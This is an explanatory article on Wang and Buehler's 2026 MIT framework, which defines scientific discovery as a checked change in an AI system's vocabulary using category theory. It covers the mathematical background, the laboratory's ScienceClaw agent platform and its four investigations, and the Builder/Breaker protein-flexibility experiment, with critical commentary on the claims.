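# The MIT category-theoretic AI scientist: Wang and Buehler's self-revising discovery systems

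## The June 2026 announcement and the ideas it uses

An AI scientist is a system of AI agents that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing, testing and revising hypotheses. People normally settle the system's vocabulary before it starts work, meaning the kinds of data and model it can handle and the operations that turn one kind into another. In *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler (2026) define scientific discovery as a checked change in that vocabulary. Both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Buehler's laboratory studies the mechanics of proteins and other materials. They state the definition in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, and apply it to two AI systems from the laboratory. One looked for a formula that predicts which parts of a protein are flexible.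 The other chose between two descriptions of a network of fibers.

Wang and Buehler posted the preprint on 31 May 2026. On 5 June Buehler announced it on X, where he wrote that an AI had for the first time discovered "the scientific vocabulary it reasons in".

### What Buehler claimed

Buehler made four claims in the post, and each needs its own evidence. One is that the system perceives the shift to a new vocabulary without intervention. Supporting this would take a record of the run showing that the software detected the change while it was working. If a researcher finds the change in the logs later, that shows only that the change happened.

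Buehler also presented the result as a first, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a vocabulary. DreamCoder, an older system that writes short programs, solves a batch of tasks, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into named library functions, and uses the larger library on later tasks. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) credit it with a bounded version of concept invention, meaning that it works only in formal languages, on a fixed range of tasks, with a scoring rule that people supply. A defender of Buehler's claim could answer that library functions are not scientific concepts and that nobody tested them against laboratory measurements. The claim to be first is plausible only if it is limited to scientific vocabulary.

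Buehler also said that novelty becomes objective. Reviewers usually judge by feel whether a result is new. Under the paper's definition, they would instead check whether the old vocabulary could have expressed the result. If it could, the result is not a discovery in this sense, however much it surprises people.

The boldest of the four claims is that the work solves the evaluation problem of open-endedness. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new and increasingly complex results without settling down. Researchers have had trouble measuring this. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, argues that this is because most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. A framework whose vocabulary can grow does address that difficulty, but somebody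 or something still has to write down the larger vocabulary before anyone can measure with it.

Later in June, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) wrote in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that the field still had "no coherent definition of open-endedness". Earlier attempts had called a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel (the future is harder to predict than the present) and learnable (what the observer has seen so far helps predict what comes next). Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behavior forever without getting better at anything. Their own definition is based on how much information about its surroundings an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and whether that amount can keep growing in proportion to time. It does not involve vocabularies, so it measures something different from the proposal in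 Buehler's post, which had appeared less than a month earlier.

### How people received it

The post drew about 27,000 views within hours. Rohan Paul, who summarizes AI papers on X, and the AI writer Carlos Perez posted about the work. Dan Roy, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, joked about people who learn category theory. The education site DAIR.AI put the paper at the top of its ten picks for the week of May 31, 2026.

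Wang and Buehler describe two implementations, link to public code for both, and give a worked run with numerical results for each. In Builder/Breaker, one agent picks proteins on which the current model is likely to fail, and the other revises the model. CategoryScienceClaw adds a layer of typed records and checks to ScienceClaw, the laboratory's platform for running many research agents at once. The site gentic.news wrongly reported that the paper is purely theoretical and "offers no implementation" in *MIT Paper Formalizes Self-Revising AI Scientists...*, an article it labels as AI-generated and also posted on DEV Community, a site for programmers.

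The article's complaint about missing benchmarks was better supported. Wang and Buehler include a table, which they describe as "deliberately not a leaderboard", that compares how their systems and several others from the same line of research are built. It gives no scores on a common test.

### Retrieval, search and discovery

The paper is based on a distinction between three things an AI scientist can do. A system that studies how proteins move might have a vocabulary of protein structures, a few quantities it can compute from a structure, and formulas that combine those quantities in permitted ways.

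Retrieval adds a known item. For example, the system fetches the structure of the enzyme adenylate kinase from a public database and stores it in the place it already had for protein structures.

In search, the system works within its existing vocabulary. It adjusts a coefficient in its formula, adds a threshold, or tries a new combination of quantities, and keeps whatever fits the measurements best. Even if no human has ever written down the resulting formula, finding it still counts as search because the rules for writing formulas already allowed it.

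Discovery changes the system's vocabulary. In Wang and Buehler's example, the formula works for compact proteins but keeps failing on proteins that bend at a hinge, and no adjustment repairs it. The formula treats softness as local, but in a hinged protein the softness of one spot shows up through a motion of the whole molecule. The system then adds a new kind of quantity that links local softness to that motion. Adding a new operation, tool or test for accepting results would also change the vocabulary. To count as discovery, the change must also pass a declared test and leave the old evidence available for inspection.

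Cao and Yang draw nearly the same distinction, between searching a space and changing the space. Their historical examples include negative numbers, which made sense of subtractions that had been impermissible, and entropy, which let physicists state regularities that were hard to see in the older terms. Long before either paper, the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had written about such changes, Kuhn about changes of paradigm and Lakatos about research programs that revise their assumptions under pressure from anomalies. Wang and Buehler cite both and take from them the practical question of how an artificial system can record, verify and reuse the moment when evidence forces such a change.

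Whether a step is search or discovery depends on the vocabulary that somebody wrote down beforehand. If the designers of the protein system had allowed the new kind of quantity from the start, the system could have reached the same formula by search. The test is objective in the sense that two people using the same written vocabulary should reach the same verdict, but it doesn't specify who should write the vocabulary or how much it should allow.

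### Agents and AI scientists

In this field, an agent is usually a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running code or querying a database, reads the result, and chooses again. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an essay on scientific discovery and AI, distinguishes agents from assistants by how long their tasks are and how independently they work. Both systems in the MIT paper run on OpenAI models, Builder/Breaker on GPT-5.5 and CategoryScienceClaw on GPT-5.2.

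Several agents together can cover a good part of a research project, with one reading the literature, another proposing hypotheses, and others designing tests or criticizing the results. People call such teams AI scientists, co-scientists or, less often, hypothesis machines. *Quo Vadis?* gives Sakana's AI Scientist of 2024 and Google's Co-Scientist as examples, and notes that current systems still work under human supervision.

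The British research funder ARIA uses a stricter definition. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), it reserves the term "AI scientist" for autonomous, closed-loop systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. ARIA published this on 3 June, two days before Buehler's post, and described an unsettled debate over whether these models, given enough computing power, can infer really new rules or only derive simple consequences of what they saw in training. In his announcement, Buehler in effect claimed that at least one system can infer new rules. But the looser sense of "AI scientist" fits the MIT systems better than ARIA's does. Wang and Buehler say that current systems get their starting vocabulary "by engineering choice", and they list learning it from data as an open problem.

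### Categories, functors and natural transformations

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane invented category theory in the early 1940s to compare constructions in topology precisely with those in algebra. Computer scientists later used it to describe programs and databases. The database use is the relevant one here, and it requires only three definitions.

A category consists of objects and arrows (often called morphisms). Each arrow runs from one object to another, or back to the same one. If one arrow ends where a second begins, the two compose into a single arrow. In a longer chain, composing any adjacent pair first gives the same result. Every object also has an identity arrow, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged.

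The smallest useful example in the paper has an object for protein structures and an object for contact graphs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, folded up in space, and a structure lists where each residue sits. The contact graph throws most of that away. It has a dot for every residue and a line between any two that lie close together, within 10 ångströms (a billionth of a meter) in the protein experiment. One arrow connects the two objects:

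$$\text{Structure} \xrightarrow{\ \text{build}\ } \text{ContactGraph}$$

Wang and Buehler call this kind of category a schema, in which the objects are types of research record and the arrows are the operations allowed between them. Adding a third object, Model, and an arrow "fit" from ContactGraph to Model also gives an arrow from Structure to Model, by composition. The schema doesn't contain any proteins yet, so it is like a set of database tables with headings but no rows.

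A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it respects composition and identities:

$$F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f), \qquad F(\mathrm{id}_A) = \mathrm{id}_{F(A)}$$

To put data into a schema, take a functor $I$ from the schema to the category whose objects are sets and whose arrows are ordinary functions. Say the system holds two structures of adenylate kinase, which opens and closes like a hinge. The database codes are 4AKE for the open form and 1AKE for the closed one. Then $I(\text{Structure})$ is the set containing 4AKE and 1AKE, $I(\text{ContactGraph})$ is the set of their two contact graphs, and $I(\text{build})$ is the function that takes each structure to its own graph. In this way the functor stores the records together with the facts about which came from which. (The technical name for a functor from a schema to sets is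 a copresheaf.)

A functor requires every structure to have a graph. In a real laboratory, a system may hold a structure that nobody has processed, so Wang and Buehler let the functions be partial where necessary.

Functors can also map one schema to another. If the laboratory enlarges its schema, a functor maps each old type and operation to its counterpart in the new schema. A standard construction, the left Kan extension, then transfers the old records to it.

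That leaves the natural transformation, which compares two functors between the same categories. Let $I$ be the system's records on Monday and $J$ its records on Tuesday, after it has added a third protein. A natural transformation $\alpha$ from $I$ to $J$ gives, for each type, a function from Monday's records of that type to Tuesday's. The obvious choice sends every record to its own copy. The functions must also agree with the operations, so that for every structure $x$ on file on Monday:

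$$J(\text{build})\bigl(\alpha_{\text{Structure}}(x)\bigr) = \alpha_{\text{ContactGraph}}\bigl(I(\text{build})(x)\bigr)$$

On the left, we find 4AKE in Tuesday's records and then look up its graph. On the right, we take Monday's graph of 4AKE and find its copy in Tuesday's records. Both routes should end at the same graph. Suppose that overnight somebody changed the distance that counts as a contact and made the new graph the official one for 4AKE, but kept the old graph on file. The left-hand route then ends at the new graph and the right-hand route at the old one, so the equation fails. Wang and Buehler want the equation to catch such changes. In their framework, an update to the records must be a natural transformation that never merges two distinct old records, so a system can add to its history but cannot rewrite it unnoticed.

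None of this mathematics is new, as Wang and Buehler acknowledge. It doesn't measure how good a model is, so the two MIT systems use scores from statistics and information theory for that.

### Minimum description length

A model with more adjustable parts can nearly always fit its data more closely, so closeness of fit alone is a poor guide. The minimum description length principle (MDL) charges for the parts. It imagines sending the data to somebody else in as few bits as possible. The sender may transmit a model first, if that makes the data shorter to send, but has to pay for the model too:

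$$L(M, D) = L_{\text{model}}(M) + L_{\text{data}}(D \mid M)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $D$ is the data, and the last term is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the receiver knows the model. The preferred model is the one with the smallest total.

As a toy example, suppose each residue in a protein is either rigid or flexible, and nine in ten are rigid. Without a model, each label takes one bit. With the model "90 percent are rigid", the sender can use a short code for the common label and a long one for the rare label. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, which comes to 0.15 bits for a rigid residue and 3.32 for a flexible one. Stating the percentage itself takes 7 bits, enough to pick a whole number from 0 to 100.

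| | 10 residues, 1 flexible | 100 residues, 10 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| Stating the model | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Labels, given the model | 4.7 bits | 46.9 bits |
| Total with the model | 11.7 bits | 53.9 bits |

For ten residues, describing the model takes more bits than the model saves, so it fails the MDL test. For a hundred residues in exactly the same proportions, the model shortens the total description by 46 bits and passes. The table also shows why both candidates have to be compared on the same data set. The model's total is larger for a hundred residues (53.9 bits) than for ten (11.7 bits), even though the model does far better on the hundred. In Builder/Breaker, a revised model has to beat the current one after the system refits both on all the evidence gathered so far, including the proteins that caused trouble. Wang and Buehler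 call a declared test of this kind a gate.

Cao and Yang apply the same accounting to concepts. Defining a new term takes bits, and the term is worth adding if it shortens the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than that in total. A term that takes 20 bits to define and saves 3 bits per use gives a net saving by the seventh use. They also require that the term make some problems solvable that were previously out of reach within a given search budget.

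Cao and Yang also see a limit to this kind of bookkeeping, which they call the verifier gap. The problems that would justify a new concept may not exist yet, or nobody may be able to state them in the old vocabulary. A gate like the one in Builder/Breaker can therefore show only that a new term is worth adding given the evidence collected so far. Entropy and the gene became important because of the theories and experiments that people later built with them, and no score on the evidence available when these concepts were introduced could have measured that.

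### The Akaike information criterion

CategoryScienceClaw uses a different score in its fiber-network run, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Tarry Singh, in *Your AI Doesn't Discover Anything. Here's the Math That Proves It*, an essay on the MIT paper, gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters fitted to the data, and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the model assigns to the observed data at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower AIC is better, so each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than one to justify its inclusion. Suppose a model with two parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −50, which gives an AIC of 104. If a third parameter raises the log-likelihood to −48, the AIC falls to 102 and the larger model is preferred. If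 it raises the log-likelihood only to −49.5, the AIC rises to 105 and the smaller model is preferred.

AIC adds a penalty of two points for every parameter, whereas the MDL penalty depends on how many bits it takes to write the model down in the chosen code. Both scores can only be used to compare models that predict the same data. Wang and Buehler also require the winning model in the fiber-network run to pass a set of diagnostic checks. Those checks matter because AIC only ranks the candidates against each other, and a mediocre model will beat a very poor one by a wide margin.

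## From concept diagrams of materials to teams of research agents, 2011 to March 2026

When Buehler announced the AI scientist, he had worked with category theory for fifteen years and with teams of language-model agents for about two. At first, he used category theory as a way for people to write down what they knew about a material, and the work had nothing to do with AI.

### Ologs

An olog, short for "ontology log", is a category whose objects and arrows are labeled in ordinary language. Each object is a box containing a phrase, such as "a protein" or "a genetic code". An arrow labeled "has" could link those two boxes to form the sentence "a protein has a genetic code". Spivak and Kent (2011) introduced these diagrams in *Ologs* as similar to database schemas but much easier for people to write and change.

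People drew concept maps with boxes and arrows long before ologs, but the arrows in an olog follow a stricter rule. *Gene ologs* (2019) explains that each arrow must be a function, which takes every item in one box to exactly one item in the next. "Has as mother" is a function, but "has as child" is not, because a person may have three children or none. Functions compose, so following "has as mother" twice gives another function, which takes a person to their maternal grandmother.

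The writer can also declare that two paths always end in the same place. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) gives the example of a small company where every employee has a manager and a department. The schema includes an equation stating that employees work in the same department as their managers, which a plain graph of boxes and arrows cannot express.

In *Category theoretic analysis of hierarchical protein materials and social networks* (2011), Spivak, Giesa, Buehler and a fourth researcher used ologs to compare two systems with almost nothing physical in common. The first system was a protein filament under tension, either an alpha-helix or an amyloid fibril. They reduced it to "bricks" (stretches of the protein's backbone) and "glue" (clusters of hydrogen bonds). Bricks and glue have to alternate, because two adjacent bricks would not stick together. One of the two filaments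 also has a "lifeline", a hidden length of backbone that still joins neighboring bricks after the glue breaks.

The second system was a chain of people who text their nearest neighbors and work together on a task. People take the place of bricks, and their means of communication that of glue. The researchers wrote an olog for each system and showed that, apart from the labels, the two ologs were the same category.

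They hoped that results about social networks could then guide research on proteins, and vice versa. The match is weak evidence for that, since they had built the social network to fit. It does show that an analogy can be written as an olog precisely enough for someone else to check it box by box. But the models are qualitative, so the olog can record that the lifeline is stronger than the glue but can't predict how much force either can take.

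Giesa, Spivak and Buehler returned to the subject in 2012 with a paper on how to replace one component of a material with another while keeping the material's function. They called this the building block replacement problem. An olog helps because it describes a component by its role, which a different substance may also fill. In *Categorical prototyping* (2016), Brommer, Giesa and colleagues used category theory to transfer the mechanics of a nanoscale system to 3D-printed models.

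### Moving data to a new schema

Spivak's *Functorial Data Migration*, published in a journal in 2012, is about what happens to data when the schema changes. His main example starts with two tables, one listing three people with their social security numbers and the other listing four people with their salaries. The new schema has a single table with columns for both. A functor $F$ from the old schema to the new one sends both old tables to the new table.

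Any such functor gives three ways of moving data. One of them, $\Delta_F$, goes backward. It takes data $J$ in the new schema and splits it up into the old tables, which amounts to composing two functors: $\Delta_F(J) = J \circ F$. The other two go forward. $\Pi_F$ keeps only the people it can match in both tables, and in the example there are two of them. $\Sigma_F$ keeps all seven rows and puts a placeholder wherever a value is missing. Alice Jones, who was in both of the old tables, now has two rows:

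| Name | Social security number | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Jones | 198-877 | placeholder A |
| Alice Jones | placeholder B | $100 |

$\Sigma_F$ is the left Kan extension, the construction that Wang and Buehler use to carry old records into a new vocabulary. (*Algebraic Databases* (2016) sets out how the migration functors are related to Kan extensions.) The double entry for Alice Jones is deliberate. Nothing in the old schema states that two people with the same name are the same person, so $\Sigma_F$ doesn't merge them, and it doesn't guess her salary either. The exact condition is a one-to-one correspondence between two sets of natural transformations, for all old data $I$ and all new data $J$:

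$$\{\,\Sigma_F I \to J\,\} \;\cong\; \{\,I \to \Delta_F J\,\}$$

Fitting the transferred data into $J$ is the same task as fitting the old data into $J$ as seen through the old schema. If $\Sigma_F$ had merged the two rows, the result could not fit into a $J$ that contains two different women called Alice Jones, although the old data would. If $\Sigma_F$ had added an eighth person, the extra choices about where in $J$ to send that person would also break the correspondence. The condition therefore rules out unforced merging and unforced additions.

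The idea of treating a database as a functor is older than Spivak's paper. In *Functorial Data Migration: From Theory to Practice* (2015), Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues trace it to Rosebrugh and others in the late 1990s. They also describe a query language built on the three functors and apply the method to data about manufacturers in a supply chain.

In all of this work a person supplies $F$. The functors carry data along $F$ whether or not it is a good translation, and they don't indicate when a schema needs replacing. *Quantifying analogy of concepts via ologs and wiring diagrams* (2024) came closer to a machine that learns. It treats an olog as the internal knowledge of an autonomous system, with a table for each type that lists every instance the system knows of at time $t$. In its notation, the types do not depend on $t$.

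### The laboratory's first agent teams

In 2024, Buehler and Alireza Ghafarollahi published ProtAgents, a team of language-model agents that designs proteins using physics simulations and machine-learning tools. The agents criticize one another's proposals, and the simulations can show that a design fails.

The same two researchers published SciAgents and Sparks in 2025. SciAgents works further upstream, on hypotheses, which its agents develop by reasoning over a graph of scientific concepts. Sparks goes from an idea to a plan that a computer can execute, runs it, and writes a report on the results. Ghafarollahi and Buehler used it to look for general principles of protein design. Wang and Buehler later described all three systems in the same way, as a set of artifact types together with some test for accepting new artifacts. (An artifact is any recorded item of research work, such as a structure,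 a model or a report.)

### ScienceClaw and Infinite

Wang, Marom and colleagues posted *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* on 15 March 2026. They wanted a system more open than a single team working on a single project. The paper describes ScienceClaw, which runs the agents and their tools, and Infinite, a forum where the agents publish.

Other groups had similar plans that winter. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages a person's files and email, came out in November 2025, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, followed in January. In February, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) described ClawdLab, where agents look for work themselves, criticize each other's results and vote on them. Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) announced a research exchange at Harvard one day after the ScienceClaw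 paper. The Kempner Institute, in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, names OpenClaw and Moltbook as the inspiration for the exchange.

**Skills and artifacts.** Each ScienceClaw agent has a profile with its interests, preferred tools and reasoning style, so a genomics agent and a chemistry agent approach the same question differently. The tools, called skills, numbered more than 300 by mid-March. They include literature searches, protein-structure databases and chemistry software, and all return results in one standard format. A language model, usually a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, chooses up to five skills for a question and runs them in sequence.

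Every use of a skill creates an artifact that nobody can alter afterward. Each artifact has a unique address, a type from a fixed list, a digital fingerprint of its contents and the addresses of its parents, the artifacts used as its inputs. The parent addresses form a trail, called provenance, that anyone can follow from a number in a published finding back to the raw output of a tool.

**Open needs.** An agent that has combined several results can attach up to two requests for further data, for instance the structure of a particular mutant protein. The requests go into an index that all agents can read. A component called the ArtifactReactor ranks them by "pressure":

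$$\text{pressure} = 2.0\,n + 1.0\,c + 0.5\,d + 0.2\,a$$

Here $n$ is $1/(1+\text{number of answers so far})$, $c$ is the number of similar requests in the investigation, $d$ is the number of steps from the start of the chain to the parent artifact, and $a$ is the logarithm of one plus the request's age in minutes.

The largest weight is on $n$, which rewards unanswered requests, but $n$ is never more than 1 and $c$ has no upper limit. If two requests are both an hour old with $d = 2$, one for protein data that five agents want and that already has two answers scores about 7.5, while one from a single agent with no answers scores about 4.8. In practice, the formula favors popular questions over neglected ones, which is sensible for getting agents to converge but less suited to finding what everybody has overlooked.

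The agents coordinate without a planner. When an agent's skills fit a high-pressure request, the reactor runs the matching skill. It can also run a skill without a request if an artifact has a data field with the same name as one of the skill's inputs. This test is loose, since "sequence" might mean DNA in one place and protein in another. A separate rule catches some of these errors by limiting each agent to the types of data its preferred tools cover. When several artifacts fit the same skill, the reactor merges them and lists them all as parents of the result. An optional layer looks for stalled branches, duplicates and contradictions, then splits, merges or reattaches them.

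The agents don't need a central planner for any of this, but the software includes one. If a user types in a topic, an "orchestrator" creates two to five agents, writes a task list and starts them. The diagram of the peptide investigation described below also shows some agents calling others directly, alongside links that arose through the reactor. "Plannerless" therefore describes the reactor better than the whole platform.

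Every six hours, an agent reads the forum, Infinite, looks for gaps, chooses a hypothesis, investigates it and posts its findings. Each post has separate fields for hypothesis, method, findings and open questions, and displays the provenance. Agents can vote, comment and link one post to another as a citation, contradiction, extension or replication. Votes add up to "karma". An agent with karma of −100 or below can't post, and one with at least 200 karma and a reputation score of 1,000 can help moderate. People can chat with an agent or redirect it to a new question, which goes to the front of its queue.

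Wang and colleagues write that karma rises with the depth of an agent's provenance, but give no data. Other language models could just as well vote for posts that merely look thorough.

### The four investigations

Wang and colleagues report four investigations and say that nobody redirected the agents during any of them. However, people produced the reports and figures for the ceramics and resonance studies.

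| Investigation | Agents | Tools | Artifacts | Artifacts that combine results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide for a tumor receptor | 10 | 23 | 177 | 57 |
| Light, stiff ceramics | 8 | 10 | 73 | 22 |
| Resonance in biology, materials and music | 13 | 12 | 159 | 19 |
| Cities and metal grains | 9 | 23 | 52 | 25 |

The peptide agents looked for changes that would help a short protein chain bind to SSTR2, a receptor that is unusually abundant in 80 to 90 percent of neuroendocrine tumors. They started from the sequence AGCKNFFWKTFTSC, where each letter stands for an amino acid. Some agents studied a known structure of the receptor with a peptide attached, some compared related peptides, and others scored mutations with ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. The peptide comparisons and the ESM-2 scores both suggested that the region around W-K-T tolerates change poorly.

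Yet the candidate they put forward, MGLKNFFLKTFTSC, replaces the W in that region. It also lacks one of the two cysteines (C) that could bond to close the chain into a ring, although the agents concluded that shorter, ring-shaped peptides were the more promising route to a drug. The candidate ranked first by ESM-2 score, which measures how plausible a sequence is, not how well it binds. The agents ran no docking or molecular dynamics simulations, and Wang and colleagues call the results hypothesis-generating.

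The ceramics study was a database search for materials with a density below 5 grams per cubic centimeter and a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) above 200 gigapascals. Of 212 candidates, 14 passed, and 7 of those were also thermodynamically stable. The best two, boron carbide and boron suboxide, are well-known superhard materials, which suggests the pipeline works but doesn't add to knowledge of ceramics. The agents also found two little-studied compounds, Mg₂B₂₄C and MgB₉N, and estimated the chances of making them at 38 and 31 percent.

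The resonance agents described 39 items with the same six features, such as how membrane-like an item is and how regularly its structure repeats. The items were 10 biological structures, 14 engineered materials, 7 musical instruments and 8 Bach chorales. On a map of these features, the agents found a region with no engineered materials. The nearest biological structure, the sound-producing part of a cricket's wing, was about twelve times closer to this region than the nearest engineered material.

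They then designed a ribbed membrane for that region, and a computer simulation put the best version's lowest frequency at 2,116 hertz, inside the target band of 2,000 to 8,000. Nobody has reported building it. The simulation supports the design but doesn't test the map, which depends on the choice of features. A chorale has no membrane, so its position on the map rests on an analogy the agents had already drawn.

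In the last study, agents investigated whether street networks grow like the grains in a metal. They found 18 papers in two groups that never cited each other, drew 33 concepts from each field and matched some of them, pairing city blocks with grains and streets with grain boundaries. They also wrote a six-rule grammar that generates branching patterns meant to represent both. After simplification to seven concepts each, the two concept networks had the same pattern of connections. Such a match is easy to get with so few nodes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests had little power. Critic agents objected that cities and metals change on different timescales and that removing a single hub concept breaks the network apart. The researchers called the result "a constrained formal analogy".

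This is much the same exercise as the 2011 comparison of proteins and social networks, except that agents drew the diagrams and did some of the criticism. The later study is also more explicit about where its analogy fails.

None of the four investigations included a laboratory test. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison on the same questions with a single agent or with a team working without the reactor. The results show that the agents can produce long, traceable chains of work, but not whether exchanging artifacts made that work better.

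### Typed records and untracked types

By March 2026 the laboratory had a platform that recorded a type and a history for every item of work, but kept no such history for the types themselves. A table in the software maps each skill to the types of artifact it can produce, and adding a new type means changing that table. Each artifact carries a schema version number for compatibility, but the number doesn't record the evidence for adding a new type or the test that type passed.

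The last two investigations produced new descriptive terms, namely the six resonance features and the grammar for cities and metals, whereas the list of ceramics came from applying thresholds to known properties. The platform had to file all of them under its existing types, so a later reader of the record would see more artifacts but no sign that the agents had begun to describe their subject in a new way.

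The operations were loosely specified too. Wang and Buehler concede that ScienceClaw implements something weaker than a schema category enforced by software. It sorts artifacts by type and lists their parents, but it doesn't check each skill against declared input and output types. Spivak's functors need one such schema before the change and another after it.

The problem of getting a machine to transform its own representational language is much older than the platform. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to AM and EURISKO, programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s to generate new concepts and rules of thumb. In August 2026 King still called it an unresolved challenge. Wang and Buehler started with the narrower question of how to tell from the record whether a system has changed its vocabulary or is still searching within the old one.

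## The protein experiment of early 2026

The record Wang and Buehler examined in most detail came from a protein experiment Buehler had already run. He built Builder/Breaker, a system whose two agents ran GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort and had to find a short formula for the flexibility of each residue. He first reported the results in *Why We Must Break the World* (2026).

### B-factors

To find a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of it and work out each atom's position from the scattered rays. An atom looks blurred if it moves, or if its position differs slightly between copies of the protein. The B-factor measures this blur. *Commutative Algebra Learning for Protein Flexibility Analysis* (2026) relates it to the mean-square displacement of an atom around its equilibrium position, and treats it as a signal of how flexible each part of the protein is.

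Builder/Breaker used one B-factor per residue, that of a particular backbone atom called the alpha carbon. It rescaled the values within each protein chain:

$$B^{(z)}_i = \frac{B_i - \text{chain average}}{\text{chain standard deviation}}$$

A residue with a value of +1 is one standard deviation more blurred than its chain's average. The formula therefore has to predict how flexibility varies within a protein, but not whether one protein is more flexible overall than another.

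### The Gaussian network model

The agents built their formulas largely from quantities in the Gaussian network model (GNM), which dates from the 1990s. Rader, Chennubhotla and colleagues (2005), in *The Gaussian Network Model*, call it probably the simplest of the models that treat a protein as an elastic network. It represents each residue as a bead at its alpha carbon and connects every pair of beads within a cutoff distance with identical springs. The model ignores chemistry, so bulky and tiny residues get the same bead. It also assumes that each bead fluctuates equally in all directions and that its displacements follow a bell curve.

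The usual cutoff is 7 ångströms. Builder/Breaker used 10, which gives every bead more neighbors.

The contacts go into a table of numbers called the Kirchhoff matrix, $\Gamma$. Each diagonal entry is the number of springs attached to that bead. Off the diagonal, the entry is −1 for two beads joined by a spring and 0 for any other pair. For three beads in a row, with springs only between neighbors, the matrix is:

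$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to split the motion of the network into independent patterns, called modes. Mathematically these are the eigenvectors $u_k$ of $\Gamma$, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that indicates how stiffly the springs resist it. The three-bead chain has three modes:

| Eigenvalue | Motion | Share of the mode at each bead ($u^2$) |
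|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three beads shift together | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1 | The ends move in opposite directions and the middle stays still | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 3 | The middle moves against both ends | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

The mode with eigenvalue 0 stretches no springs and only moves the whole protein, so the model leaves it out. The compliance of bead $i$, meaning how much it gives, is the sum over all the other modes:

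$$C_i = \sum_{\lambda_k > 0} \frac{u_{ik}^2}{\lambda_k}$$

An end bead has a compliance of (1/2)/1 + (1/6)/3, or 0.56. The middle bead has (2/3)/3, or 0.22, so it is much stiffer. The model then predicts a B-factor proportional to compliance:

$$B_i = \frac{8\pi^2 k_B T}{\gamma}\, C_i$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the temperature and $\gamma$ is the spring stiffness. All three are the same for every residue in a chain, so they cancel when the values are rescaled.

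A residue's compliance depends mostly on how crowded it is. Rader and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a residue's fluctuation is inversely proportional to its number of contacts. Buried residues come out stiff, and loops and chain ends come out soft. A protein's overall shape affects compliance mainly through the slowest modes, which have the smallest eigenvalues and so the largest weights in the sum. In a protein with two lobes, the slowest mode often swings one lobe against the other, and the residues at the hinge barely move, like the middle bead in the example.

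Compliance already includes the slowest mode, which supplies 0.50 of the end bead's compliance of 0.56. The experiment's final formula multiplies compliance by participation in the slowest mode, so it uses the same motion twice.

### How the Builder and the Breaker worked

The agents wrote each formula as a small graph. In the graph, measured quantities such as compliance pass through operations such as a logarithm or a threshold and combine into "features". The prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

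In each round, which Wang and Buehler call an outer iteration, the system adds the residues of the Breaker's chosen proteins to those from all earlier rounds. The Builder then proposes changes one at a time. It can start a formula from a new feature (a "seed"), add or remove a feature, swap one feature for another, or adjust a threshold. The system keeps a change if it passes the minimum description length (MDL) gate. Before each comparison, the system refits the old formula, which would otherwise be at a disadvantage because its coefficients came from easier proteins.

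Over the whole run, the gate accepted 25 of 388 proposed changes, or 6.4 percent. It accepted 3 percent of proposals to add a feature, compared with 11 percent of swaps and 21 percent of seeds. Accepted additions lengthened the formula by 33.9 bits on average and reduced the error by 50.3 bits. Accepted removals shortened the formula by 27.4 bits and increased the error by only 3.9 bits.

Wang and Buehler describe the Breaker's evidence as "staged". It began with compact proteins, then moved to floppy chain ends and hinges, and ended with a mixture. If people planned these stages in advance, the Breaker had less freedom than its name suggests.

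### The four iterations

| Iteration | Proteins added | Residues so far | Accepted formula | Formula length | MDL gain | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compact | 122 | Local fluctuation only | 44 bits | | 0.48 |
| 1 | Flexible chain ends | 263 | Adds terms for chain ends and slow motion | 83 bits | 9.0 bits | 0.68 |
| 2 | Hinged | 691 | Reorganized around collective motion, without the chain-end terms | 69 bits | 37.3 bits | 0.54 |
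| 3 | Mixed | 1,171 | One product of two quantities | 59 bits | 54.3 bits | 0.41 |

R² is the share of the variation in B-factors that the formula explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that does no better than predicting the average B-factor for every residue.

The hinged proteins in iteration 2 included the open and closed forms of adenylate kinase. The iteration added 428 residues, and adenylate kinase from the bacterium *E. coli* has 214, so two structures of this enzyme would account for the entire addition. If so, the agents reorganized the formula around a single hinged protein.

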